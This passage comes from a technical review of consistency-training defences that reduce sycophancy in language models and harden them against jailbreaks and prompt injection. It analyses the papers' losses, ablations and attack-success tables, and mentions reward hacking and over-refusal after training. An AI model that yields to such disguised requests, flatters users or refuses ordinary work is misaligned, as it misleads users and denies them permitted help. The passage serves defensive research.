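| Clean pattern *P* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrapped pattern *Q* | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
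| Average *M* | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

In the first sum, every question token has the ratio *P*/*M* = 1.25, so the sum is ln 1.25 = 0.2231. In the second, the question tokens have a total weight of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.75, and the wrapper has a weight of 0.4 and a ratio of 2, so the sum is 0.6 ln 0.75 + 0.4 ln 2 = 0.1047. The divergence is half the total of the two sums, or about 0.164 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The largest possible value is ln 2, about 0.693, reached when no token has weight in both patterns.

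The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the ratio of the two patterns directly. Measured from the wrapped pattern to the clean one, it would be infinite here, because the clean pattern gives the wrapper zero weight and the formula would divide by zero. Using the average *M* avoids this because *M* is positive wherever either pattern is.

The figure of 0.164 depends on counting the wrapper's column. An implementation might instead keep only the columns both prompts share and rescale them to sum to one. Dividing (0.3, 0.18, 0.12) by 0.6 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is the clean pattern, so the divergence is zero even though two fifths of the head's attention goes to the user's opinion.

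An attention head naturally produces the proportional shrinkage in this example. It gives each earlier token a score, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the sum of the exponentials. An extra token makes the sum larger, which shrinks all other weights by the same factor if their scores stay the same. In the first layer, no information has moved between positions yet, so a remark before the question leaves the scores among the question's tokens unchanged when training starts, at least in models that score tokens by relative distance. The rescaled loss would then be zero in that layer however much attention the remark attracted. It would become positive only in later layers, after the remark had changed the question's states.

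Including attention to the wrapper makes the loss much stricter. If the loss were zero in every layer, no matching token would attend to the wrapper, so the wrapper could not affect their states. But the loss does not constrain what information a head copies from the tokens it does attend to, since the value and output matrices can change without altering the attention patterns in their own layer. ACT restricts that information directly, and MLPCT restricts it through the MLP features.

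Gautam and colleagues do not make clear which variant they used. Their formula gives both patterns *n* columns, and they also use *n* for the number of shared tokens, which would fit the rescaled version. But they explain that they want to stop the user's framing from drawing attention away from the question, and that they chose this divergence partly because it stays finite when the two patterns cover different tokens. Neither reason would matter much if the loss left out the wrapper, so the strict version seems more likely.

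The reported loss stays near 0.01 during training. Under the strict version, if the wrapper only takes weight proportionally from the other tokens, this corresponds to an average head giving the wrapper about 3 percent of its attention.

### Choosing the attention loss

Gautam and colleagues compared seven candidate losses for attention over 5,000 training steps. These included the Jensen–Shannon divergence, squared differences between attention patterns (for each head or averaged over heads), and squared differences between the heads' output vectors. The loss on output vectors was the least stable, with values that grew exponentially in the later layers. The researchers chose the Jensen–Shannon loss because it had the smoothest training curve and similar values in all layers.

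The paper compares how the losses behave in training and gives no bias rates for the six rejected candidates. It reports values in the hundreds for the losses based on squared differences. The squared distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2, so the implementation must have summed many such distances or multiplied them by a constant. The gap between "hundreds" and 0.01 may therefore have little to do with the merits of the formulas.

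### Matrices, layers and weights

The remaining ablations each change one setting and keep the others fixed. They use Gemma 3 4B and a single pass through 4,000 sycophancy prompts. By default, they train only the query and value matrices, whereas the paper describes both methods as training all four attention matrices. The table gives the bias rate (BRR) after training. Before training, it was 53.2% in the MLPCT experiments and 51.7% in the AttCT experiments.

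| Setting | Choice | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | query and value matrices, all layers, equal weights | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained matrices | query, key, value | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| | query, key, value, output | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Layers in the loss | last half | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| | last quarter | 10.8 | below 0.1 |
| Layer weights | linear | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| | exponential | 7.2 | 2.2 |

For MLPCT, the most important of these settings is which matrices are trained. The remaining bias rate halves when all four are trained instead of two, which Gautam and colleagues explain by saying that the model requires full control over what reaches the frozen MLP blocks. With all four trained, AttCT did slightly worse on MMLU, which they attribute to chance, but its bias rate on a separate held-out set fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percent. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 32 made little difference to AttCT.

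The paper calls the two unequal weighting schemes "decay", but their formulas give later layers more weight, and the exponential one gives the first layer none. Neither scheme helped. In the MLPCT experiments, normalising the states before computing the distance changed the bias rate from 7.0 to 6.4 percent. If normalising means dividing each state by its length, it should not affect a cosine distance, so the 0.6-point change is noise and gives a rough idea of how large a difference could be due to chance. The bias rate of the untrained model also varies by more than a point between the paper's tables.

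Restricting the loss to later layers made MLPCT worse but, if anything, improved AttCT. Gautam and colleagues conclude from the MLPCT result that the circuits behind sycophancy span all layers, and from the AttCT result that the useful attention signal lies in the last layers. Neither result locates sycophancy very precisely, because a loss computed only on the last quarter of the layers can still change the weights of earlier layers, whose output affects the later attention patterns. The ablation by Irpan and colleagues, which froze the first half of the network, is a more direct test of where the change must happen.

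Gautam and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary data into AttCT training, which weakened its effect on sycophancy.

### The puzzle of the normalised squared error

The choice of distance had the largest effect. MLPCT left a bias rate of 7.0 percent with cosine distance and 9.4 percent with smooth L1, which grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones. The rate was 16.4 percent with plain squared error and 35.8 percent with squared error between states scaled to length one. Gautam and colleagues say the last rate was so high because the scaling destroys informative differences in magnitude between active and inactive features.

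This explanation cannot be right as it stands. Cosine distance also ignores the length of the vectors, and it worked best. For two vectors *u* and *v* of length one,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(u, v))$$

so the normalised squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, as the earlier table shows (1.28 and 0.64). Dividing a state by its length also leaves the ratios between its entries unchanged, so an active feature still stands out from an inactive one. And if magnitude were important, the plain squared error, which retains it, should have beaten cosine distance.

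The scale of the loss is a more likely cause. Software usually averages squared errors over the entries of a vector. With 10,000 entries in the hidden state, a cosine distance of 0.64 would become a loss of 1.28/10,000, or 0.000128, which is 5,000 times smaller. AdamW normally cancels out this factor. But it adds a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides each gradient by, so the updates shrink once the gradients are not much larger than this constant. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic could have a similar effect.

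No experiment has confirmed this inference from the formulas. An easy test would be to multiply the normalised loss by half the number of entries, which makes it equal to the cosine distance, and repeat the run. If the bias rate then fell to around 7 percent, the ablation would have measured a scaling problem, and the ranking of the other distances would also need rechecking.

### Sycophancy in five models

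For the main comparison, Gautam and colleagues trained five open models with each of the four methods, again on 4,000 sycophancy prompts for one pass. The table gives the bias rate in percent, first for MMLU questions with a suggested wrong answer and then for the held-out set. A negative value means the model picked the wrong answer less often when the user suggested it than when the user didn't.

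| Model | Before training | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 / 43.6 | 0.1 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 10.4 | 1.3 / 0.9 | 52.4 / 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 / 26.7 | −0.8 / 0.6 | 2.7 / 3.9 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 41.3 / 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 / 18.3 | 1.9 / 0.2 | 1.4 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 0.5 | 18.9 / 12.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 / 25.2 | −0.2 / 1.5 | 7.2 / 4.1 | 8.6 / 0.1 | 24.2 / 13.3 |
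| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 / 30.9 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 2.5 / 8.6 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 24.5 / 33.1 |

The three representation-level methods greatly reduce the effect of a suggested answer. On average, ACT leaves 3 percent of the original bias rate on MMLU, AttCT 8.5 percent and MLPCT 10 percent. AttCT does best on the held-out set, with 1.9 percent left, compared with 4 percent for ACT and 19 percent for MLPCT. No method changed MMLU accuracy on plain questions by more than 1.6 points in any of the five models. In the abstract for the conference version, Gautam and colleagues call the new methods competitive with earlier ones. That is a fair summary when the comparison is with ACT, which matches the residual stream, because neither new method is clearly better.

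For three of the models, Gautam and colleagues also combined the two methods with the lowest bias rates on MMLU, either alternating between them or applying them one after the other. No combination beat the better single method on MMLU. In Qwen3 4B, ACT alone brought the bias rate to about zero, while combinations of ACT and MLPCT left it at 3.4 to 7.1 percent.

The gains were far smaller on a different sycophancy test, a set of 999 questions from Anthropic's model-written evaluations. The questions draw on a political typology quiz and on surveys of philosophers and language-processing researchers. The score is how often the model's answer matches the user's views, and 50 percent would mean no sycophancy.

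| Model | Before training | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.4 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.7 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 83.5 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.8 | 74.4 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.7 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 82.7 |

ACT lowered the average from about 90 to 80 percent, only a quarter of the way to 50. MLPCT and AttCT closed about a sixth of that gap. Gautam and colleagues list this benchmark among the problems that no current consistency method solves.

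The difference between the two tests probably reflects what the models learned to ignore. In training, the wrapper was a remark that favoured one of the options. In Anthropic's questions, users reveal their views by describing themselves, and most of the questions concern opinions, on which the model has no firm answer of its own to return to. A model can learn to disregard "I think it's B" and still adapt its political answers to the user. A near-zero bias rate on suggested answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped being sycophantic in general.

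BCT has the lowest average on this test only because Gemma 3 27B fell to 46.2 percent after BCT, while the other four models stayed between 82 and 93 percent. The same run hardly changed Gemma 3 27B's bias rate on MMLU, and the paper does not explain the outlier.

### Why BCT barely worked

On prompts with suggested answers, BCT reduced the bias rate on MMLU by only 5 percent and made Qwen3 8B slightly worse. This contradicts two earlier papers. Chua and colleagues used BCT to reduce the same kind of bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo by 86 percent, and Irpan and colleagues found BCT and ACT equally good.

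Both papers that compare BCT with ACT test Gemma 3 4B and 27B. Irpan and colleagues report how often a model avoided the suggested answer rather than a bias rate. Their figures can be roughly converted to bias rates by assuming that a model's errors on plain questions are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The table shows the share of the original bias rate left after training, where 1 means no improvement.

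| Model | Method | Irpan and colleagues (estimate) | Gautam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | ACT | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| | BCT | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| | BCT | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The papers' results differ for both ACT and BCT. Irpan and colleagues found that each method removed a little under half of the bias, while Gautam and colleagues found that ACT removed all of it and BCT almost none. A flaw in BCT alone would not explain both differences.

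The amount of training data is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. Chua and colleagues used 10,000 wrapped prompts and Gautam and colleagues used 4,000, but when Chua and colleagues ran BCT with only 2,000 wrapped prompts among 98,000 ordinary instructions, the result on biases absent from training was nearly the same (a BRR ratio of 0.66 instead of 0.62). However, that run included many more updates in total.

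Another difference is that Gautam and colleagues used LoRA, while Irpan and colleagues updated the full attention weights. Yet LoRA's small added matrices can evidently hold the kind of change that BCT makes, because BCT worked well with LoRA elsewhere in the paper by Gautam and colleagues. It stopped Gemma 3 27B from producing distressed replies after repeated rejection, with matrices of rank 8 and fewer than 2,000 pairs. It also stopped a Gemma model from adopting a persona, with rank 16 and 200 pairs.

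The learning rate is the most plausible explanation. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the best run. Gautam and colleagues do not state the rate for the five-model comparison, but their ablations on the same kind of data used 0.000003, while the persona experiment used a peak of 0.0002. AdamW changes each trained parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update. If the trainer processes 4,000 prompts in batches of eight, it makes 500 updates, which at a rate of 0.000003 can move a parameter by about 0.0015 in total. The persona run made only 75 updates, but its parameters could move about five times as far, even though its learning rate declined over time.

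MLPCT and AttCT worked at the low learning rate, so that rate does not prevent learning altogether. A loss on internal states may need smaller weight changes, because it produces an error signal in every layer and at every matching token for every pair in which the wrapper changes the states. BCT produces a signal only at the answer tokens, and hardly any when the model already gives its clean answer despite the suggestion, as it did for at least about half of the questions before training. A learning rate that suits the internal losses could thus leave BCT undertrained. Undertraining of BCT would not explain why ACT did so much better than in the experiments of Irpan and colleagues, who may have accepted somewhat less resistance to sycophancy in return for accuracy when choosing between runs.

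One further result suggests that BCT can reduce sycophancy more than it did when trained on sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on the held-out sycophancy set after BCT on jailbreak prompts, with no sycophancy in the training data. The bias rate fell to 42 percent of its original value, compared with 66 percent after BCT on sycophancy itself. The comparison is not entirely secure, because the same column gives 0.04 for MLPCT where the five-model results imply 0.15. Still, training on the problem itself should normally work better than training on a different one. Running BCT on the five models with a range of learning rates would show whether it is the weaker method. Until then, the results support comparisons among ACT, MLPCT and AttCT much better than they support ranking BCT below all three.

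## The clean reference and the terms that protect ordinary behaviour

The frozen starting model gives ACT, MLPCT and AttCT a fixed target. If a loss instead compared the trained model's own states on the clean and manipulated prompts, the model could minimise it by producing the same state for every input, a failure known as collapse.

A model with a single weight *w* shows how training can end up there. Suppose *w* starts at 1, and the model's internal state is 4*w* on the clean prompt and 6*w* on the wrapped prompt.

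| Loss | *w* after training | Clean state | Wrapped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| both states can move: (6*w* − 4*w*)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frozen reference: (6*w* − 4)² | 0.67 | 2.67 | 4 |

When both states can move, the loss is 4*w*², and training shrinks *w* until the model no longer distinguishes any prompts. Taking the target from the starting model prevents this, because that model's clean state stays at 4 throughout. The stop-gradient in ACT's formula would not be enough by itself. If the trainer recomputed the target from the current model at every step and held it constant only within that step, the gradient would be 24*w*, which would still push *w* towards zero and shrink the target with it. A real network has many weights and might remove the wrapper's influence without losing everything else, but a loss that lets both states move doesn't penalise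 collapse.

Methods that train on labelled data can let both sides move, because a collapsed model would get the labels wrong. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested two such methods on harmless rewordings of instructions. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from unseen tasks. One method, PPCL, penalises differences between the model's outputs on two wordings. On validation data it made the outputs of both Llama models more alike than any other method did, but the advantage disappeared on the new tasks. The other method, CoIN, pulls together the internal states of prompts with the same meaning and pushes apart those of prompts that only look similar. It separated them well when the input included the correct answer, but hardly at all on the prompt alone. Using one wording per training batch usually worked as well as these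 methods or better. Labels can therefore rule out collapse, but they don't ensure that the learned agreement extends to new tasks.

### Getting the reference from the same weights

A frozen reference would normally require a second copy of the model in memory, which takes 54 gigabytes for 27 billion parameters at two bytes each. Gautam and colleagues avoid the second copy by switching off the LoRA matrices for the clean prompt, so they need only an extra pass through the model.

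Shah and colleagues also avoid the extra pass by storing the reference activations before training. This takes little space when the loss covers only about six tokens. In a model with 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each pair requires storing about 0.9 million numbers, or less than 2 megabytes at two bytes each.

### Clean-to-clean pairs

With the frozen reference in the one-weight model, the wrapped state reaches its target of 4, but the clean state falls from 4 to 2.67. ACT's loss does not measure this damage because the trained model only processes the wrapped prompt. A larger model could learn to ignore the wrapper without changing how it handles clean prompts, but the loss doesn't favour that solution over one that changes both.

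Shah and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term is the usual ACT or BCT loss on wrapped prompts. The second is the same loss on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, with the clean prompt used both to produce the target and as the training input. In ACT, this term starts at zero and grows if training changes how the model processes ordinary text. In BCT, it trains the model on its own answers to ordinary instructions, as Chua and colleagues did.

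The number λ sets how much the second term counts. In the one-weight model, adding a clean-to-clean pair with λ = 1 gives a *w* of 0.77, a clean state of 3.08 and a wrapped state of 4.62. A larger λ would keep the clean state closer to 4 but leave more of the wrapper's influence. This trade-off is milder in a real model, which can adjust its response to the wrapper separately from its response to the clean prompt.

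The pairs also make up half of the training data. Shah and colleagues used 500 benign prompts with 500 injections, and 100 benign prompts with 100 jailbreaks. They report that the term restores lost usefulness, especially with BCT, although their reasoning models still lost some capability.

The suffix rule determines how much of each prompt the term protects. Two identical prompts share every token, so a suffix made of all their shared tokens covers the whole prompt. Shah and colleagues also describe a fixed-length suffix, which would limit the comparison to the last few tokens.

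Training on plain instructions doesn't teach the model when added context should change its answer, as a penicillin allergy should change medical advice. A developer could add such cases by using the same question, allergy included, as both the clean reference and the training prompt. Training would then penalise the model if it started to ignore the allergy.

### KL interleaving and a mistaken diagnosis

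Gautam and colleagues tried protecting the outputs instead. They interleaved AttCT training with general chat or instruction data, on which they penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model's predictions and the starting model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{current}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{current}}(v) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

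At each position of the prompt, the trainer sums over every token *v* that could come next. Suppose the starting model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0, or about 0.11. It is zero if the predictions haven't changed, even if the internal states have.

The researchers added this term because early AttCT models were severely incoherent and had lost capabilities, which they blamed on the attention loss. They later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug, fixed it, and tested AttCT on Gemma 3 4B with different amounts of interleaving. The table gives the percentage bias rates on the held-out set and on MMLU, then the percentage of Anthropic's sycophancy questions on which the model agreed with the user.

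| Interleaving ratio | Held-out bias rate | MMLU bias rate | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 76.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 83.6 |
| 10 | 27.9 | 22.9 | 89.0 |

The ratio is presumably the number of general examples for each sycophancy example. Even the small amount more than quadrupled the held-out bias rate. At a ratio of 10, AttCT had almost no effect on Anthropic's questions, where the untrained model agreed with users 90.4 percent of the time.

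Gautam and colleagues conclude that the general data interfere with the attention signal. This is probably because the KL term keeps the model's outputs close to those of the starting model, which defers to users. In many general chat prompts, the user's remarks should shape the reply, so preserving behaviour on these prompts may also preserve the tendency to treat every remark as guidance.

The ablation includes no capability scores, so it shows the drawbacks of interleaving but not whether it still had a benefit after the bug fix. A separate check suggests there was little damage to capabilities to prevent. Gautam and colleagues tested all four methods on 1,500 questions about arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy, and the scores of the Llama and Qwen models changed by at most 1.3 points. The results for the two Gemma models are less convincing because all 16 of their trained versions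 have the same score as the untrained model to three decimal places. This is hard to explain unless the test ran without the trained matrices.

The paper does not describe the bug or list the experiments it affected. The accompanying post by Gautam and colleagues does not mention the incoherence or the KL term, and it discusses interleaving only as a mixture of consistency losses.

The paper still uses the earlier remedy, KL interleaving, when training AttCT against prefill attacks and repeated rejection. For repeated rejection, it used equal amounts of the two kinds of data. This may have weakened AttCT there, although ACT and MLPCT also failed to help. The researchers also added a KL term to MLPCT on prefill data, where they report that models struggled with coherence. They don't say whether the same bug was responsible.

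### Faults in the reference

Matching copies the reference's faults along with its good behaviour. If the starting model answers a harmful request when a user asks plainly, matching teaches it to answer the disguised version too, even if it used to refuse that version. A term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour cannot correct this.

Filtering the data, as Irpan and colleagues did, helps but discards much of it. Gautam and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to 400 harmful requests and kept 175 for Gemma 3 4B and only 65 for Qwen3 4B, which already refused almost everything.

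In *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Africa and Mani tested what happens when the starting model has serious faults. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to misbehave in a controlled way. Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (bad behaviour in unrelated areas after training on narrow harmful data), but it made sycophancy worse.

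At least one of the seven methods, ACT, works on internal states, but the overall finding covers all seven together, so it does not establish that matching activations amplifies sycophancy.

Methods that train a model on selected outputs could amplify a fault. For example, suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 60 percent of the time. If a trainer samples five answers and keeps the most common kind, 68 percent of the kept answers will be sycophantic. For a fault that appears 30 percent of the time, the same vote lowers the share to 16 percent. However, Africa and Mani present evidence that the selection rule may matter less than the labelling process, in which the model generates its own training data. They think the resulting shift in the distribution of training text may be the main cause of the effects on alignment.

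Gautam and colleagues' result also suggests that training data can increase sycophancy without a consistency loss. Gemma 3 27B agreed with users on 90.7 percent of Anthropic's questions before training, and on about 94 percent after training on conversations about repeated rejection with each of the four methods. A control model trained only on ordinary instructions reached 94.6 percent.

Africa and Mani's result seems to conflict with the large reductions in sycophancy from ACT and AttCT, but the starting models probably explain the difference. The models in the ACT and AttCT experiments deferred to users but usually behaved well when the prompt contained no opinion, so the clean prompt gave a good target. A model fine-tuned to be sycophantic may offer no good target, particularly if the method compares several answers to a prompt that already contains the user's opinion.

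Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to fix a weakness of inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful data under a system prompt that describes the bad trait. The model then tends to show the trait only when that prompt is present. Three models trained this way on harmful sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9 to 40.4 percent of the time with the prompt and almost never without it.

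The researchers treated the system prompt as the wrapper and used 200 answers that each model gave without it as targets. This removed 96 to 100 percent of the misaligned answers that the prompt had brought back. Discarding poor targets first left about 126 pairs and also brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, so filtering made little difference when the reference was already good.

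### On-policy consistency training

BCT trains a model on answers that the starting model wrote in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that such training leads a model to memorise the surface form of the answers, at the expense of robustness and other abilities. In their alternative, OPCT, the model writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, then scores that answer as if it were a reply to the clean prompt. For each token *y_t*, the trainer computes

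$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{clean}})$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π_T is the teacher. If the user suggests answer C, the model might write "C" with probability 0.6 while the teacher gives it only 0.05. The difference is ln 12, or about 2.5, and training makes that token less likely. Where the two probabilities are equal, the difference is zero. Averaged over the model's own answers, these differences give the same kind of KL divergence that Gautam and colleagues used to protect general behaviour, except that the two models now receive different prompts.

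Across three models, OPCT reduced the rate of giving the user's wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, while BCT reduced it to 11.2 percent. The two methods differed more in their side effects. Using BCT against sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the starting model's.

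After jailbreak training with BCT, the same model scored below 10 percent on all three tests. This may be largely because the training did not protect behaviour on ordinary prompts. Han and colleagues describe their jailbreak data as 100 harmful requests, and a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything. When Shah and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with BCT on about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 benign ones, it lost only 2.4 points on MMLU. The tests and settings differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

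Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for how well BCT withstands adaptive attacks. In their abstract, the defence succeeds 87 percent of the time, but in their introduction, the attacker succeeds 87 percent of the time. Their results section rules out the introduction's version, with an average attack success rate of 5 percent, about 12 percent on Qwen3 4B and 4 percent on Qwen3 8B. OPCT's attack success rate is close to zero in all three sections, so its advantage over BCT here is probably modest. Han and colleagues did not compare it with ACT.

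OPCT needs more computation than BCT because the model must write new answers throughout training and the teacher must score each one. It also needs a teacher that behaves well on its own prompt, which can differ from the plain request. To teach models to mention hazards, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, and gave the model being trained only the user's question. On questions from other safety domains, OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and equally well in the third.

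This partly removes the limit on the reference, since a developer can use any prompt that brings out better behaviour than the plain request does. The same idea could work with ACT, because the question's tokens can all still be matched when an instruction comes before the question.

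## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Attackers can also target this reasoning, since a model can identify a request as harmful in its first lines and then go on to justify complying. BCT also takes more compute on these models, because the response it trains the model to copy includes all of the reasoning. Shah and colleagues compared ACT and BCT on five open-weight reasoning models as defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

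### A loss on the tokens before the reasoning

When a jailbreak rewords the whole request, the clean and wrapped prompts share only about six chat-template tokens at the end. Shah and colleagues compute the ACT loss at these tokens in every layer.

The template tokens come after the request, so attention heads can gather information from the whole prompt into these tokens' states. When a user asks plainly for something dangerous, the states presumably reflect that the request is one the model will refuse. ACT trains the model to produce the same states when the request is disguised, so that it represents both versions as the same harmful request.

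For prompt injection, the clean prompt contains a task and some data, such as a review to classify, and the wrapped prompt has an extra instruction hidden in the data. The reference activations reflect the user's task, so they differ from prompt to prompt, whereas nearly all of those in the jailbreak data should lead to a refusal.

For BCT, the starting model first wrote an answer of up to 8,192 tokens to each clean prompt, including up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Each BCT training step processes the wrapped prompt and this answer, while an ACT step processes only the prompt. If the prompt has 150 tokens and the answer 2,000, a BCT step processes about 14 times as many tokens as an ACT step.

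It is less clear whether ACT processes fewer tokens over a whole training run, because it ran for up to 70 passes through the data and most BCT models ran for four to six. With the same lengths, 70 passes of ACT process 10,500 tokens per pair, and five passes of BCT process 10,750. ACT still needs less memory for each example and no generated answers, and it doesn't need more compute when models reason for longer.

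### Injections from a fixed set

The researchers used three benchmarks to test the models trained against injections. Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI) uses classification tasks, and AlpacaFarm uses everyday instructions. SEP, which was not used in training, places the injection at the start, middle or end of the data. The table gives the ASR in percent for OPI, AlpacaFarm and SEP, in that order.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
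|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 / 50.7 / 61.6 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 1.0 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.4 / 64.8 / 73.9 | 0.7 / 0.7 / 2.7 | 0.4 / 2.5 / 4.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 24.4 / 76.9 / 73.6 | 0.0 / 2.0 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 3.1 / 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.3 / 80.3 / 73.2 | 29.6 / 39.3 / 21.7 | 4.4 / 27.6 / 14.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 56.7 / 90.6 / 96.5 | 16.5 / 34.2 / 31.7 | 13.6 / 17.8 / 45.2 |

BCT and ACT both stop nearly all fixed injections on the two Qwen models and Gemma. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning remain much more vulnerable, and BCT does better than ACT on all three benchmarks for GPT-OSS-20B. ACT has the lower attack success rate in only 8 of the 15 comparisons, although Shah and colleagues write that it tends to be the more robust method here.

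### Injections from an attacker trained against the model

Testing a model on a fixed set of injections tells us little about how it would handle an attacker who can keep adjusting, so the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model, defended or not. Each attacker had eight attempts at each of 108 AlpacaFarm prompts that it had not seen in training, and a prompt counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts broken, then the percentage for which at least one of the eight replies ignored the injection and did the user's task.

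| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 44.4 | 63.0 / 67.6 | 80.6 / 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 / 47.2 | 59.3 / 56.5 | 94.4 / 52.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100 / 33.3 | 96.3 / 37.0 | 98.1 / 36.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 / 39.8 | 37.0 / 39.8 | 57.4 / 68.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 / 2.8 | 49.5 / 47.2 | 42.6 / 22.2 |

BCT gave Qwen3-8B almost no protection against this attacker, and neither method protected Gemma. A second table in the paper lists Gemma's ASR as 100 percent under both defences, so the apparent improvement of a few points under ACT may not be real.

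ACT did better on Qwen3-8B, but the attacker still broke 59 percent of the prompts. The attacker's repeated attempts explain little of this. The same model had an ASR of 0.7 percent on AlpacaFarm's fixed injections, and eight independent attempts at that rate would break only 5 or 6 percent of prompts. The trained attacker evidently found injections that the defence didn't cover.

The task figures change the comparison between ACT and BCT for two models. Under ACT, GPT-OSS-20B resisted all eight injection attempts on 63 percent of prompts but did the user's task at least once on only 39.8 percent, so on at least 23 percent of prompts it resisted every attempt and never did the task. Under BCT, it did the task more often, although attacks also succeeded more often. By the same calculation, Phi-4-reasoning under BCT resisted every attempt but never did the task on at least 35 percent of prompts,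 so BCT's small lead over ACT on that model probably reflects damage to the model. These estimates are rough because a small language model judged whether each reply did the task.

### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues ran two tests on each model. The first test used one fixed jailbreak for each of 98 new requests. The second used 100 requests and another attacker, which was trained separately against each model and had up to 40 attempts per request. The table gives the ASR in percent, with the fixed jailbreaks first.

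| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 100 | 2.4 / 14 | 51.0 / 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 100 | 0.0 / 0 | 18.4 / 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 88 | 11.2 / 33 | 14.3 / 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 94 | 4.5 / 1 | 0.0 / 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 97 | 1.0 / 0 | 0.0 / 15.3 |

On fixed jailbreaks, BCT led to a lower attack success rate after training than ACT on GPT-OSS-20B and a slightly lower one on Phi-4-reasoning, although the paper describes ACT's rate as uniformly lower. ACT's clear advantage on these jailbreaks comes from the Qwen models. Against the trained attacker, ACT did better on four models and equaled BCT on GPT-OSS-20B.

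The attacker had practised on 15 of the 100 requests. Against Phi-4-reasoning trained with BCT, it succeeded on 67 percent of those 15 and only 6 percent of the rest. The overall rate of 15.3 percent therefore understates how often an attacker could succeed on a request it chose to practise on. Against models trained with ACT, it failed on all 15 practised requests, except with Gemma, where it succeeded on 47 percent of them.

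ACT was far more effective against trained jailbreak attackers than against trained injection attackers. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR was 0 percent for jailbreaks and 59 percent for injections. The reference activations may be part of the reason, since learning to move every disguised request towards a state that leads to refusal is probably easier than learning to recover a different task from each prompt. The injection attacker also had an easier goal, because it only had to make the reply start with a certain word, while the jailbreak attacker had to get a harmful answer.

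### Lost accuracy

The next table shows how the defences affect accuracy on ordinary tasks. For the models trained against injections, it gives accuracy in percent on OPI's tasks without any injection, and then MMLU accuracy. For the models trained against jailbreaks, it gives only MMLU accuracy.

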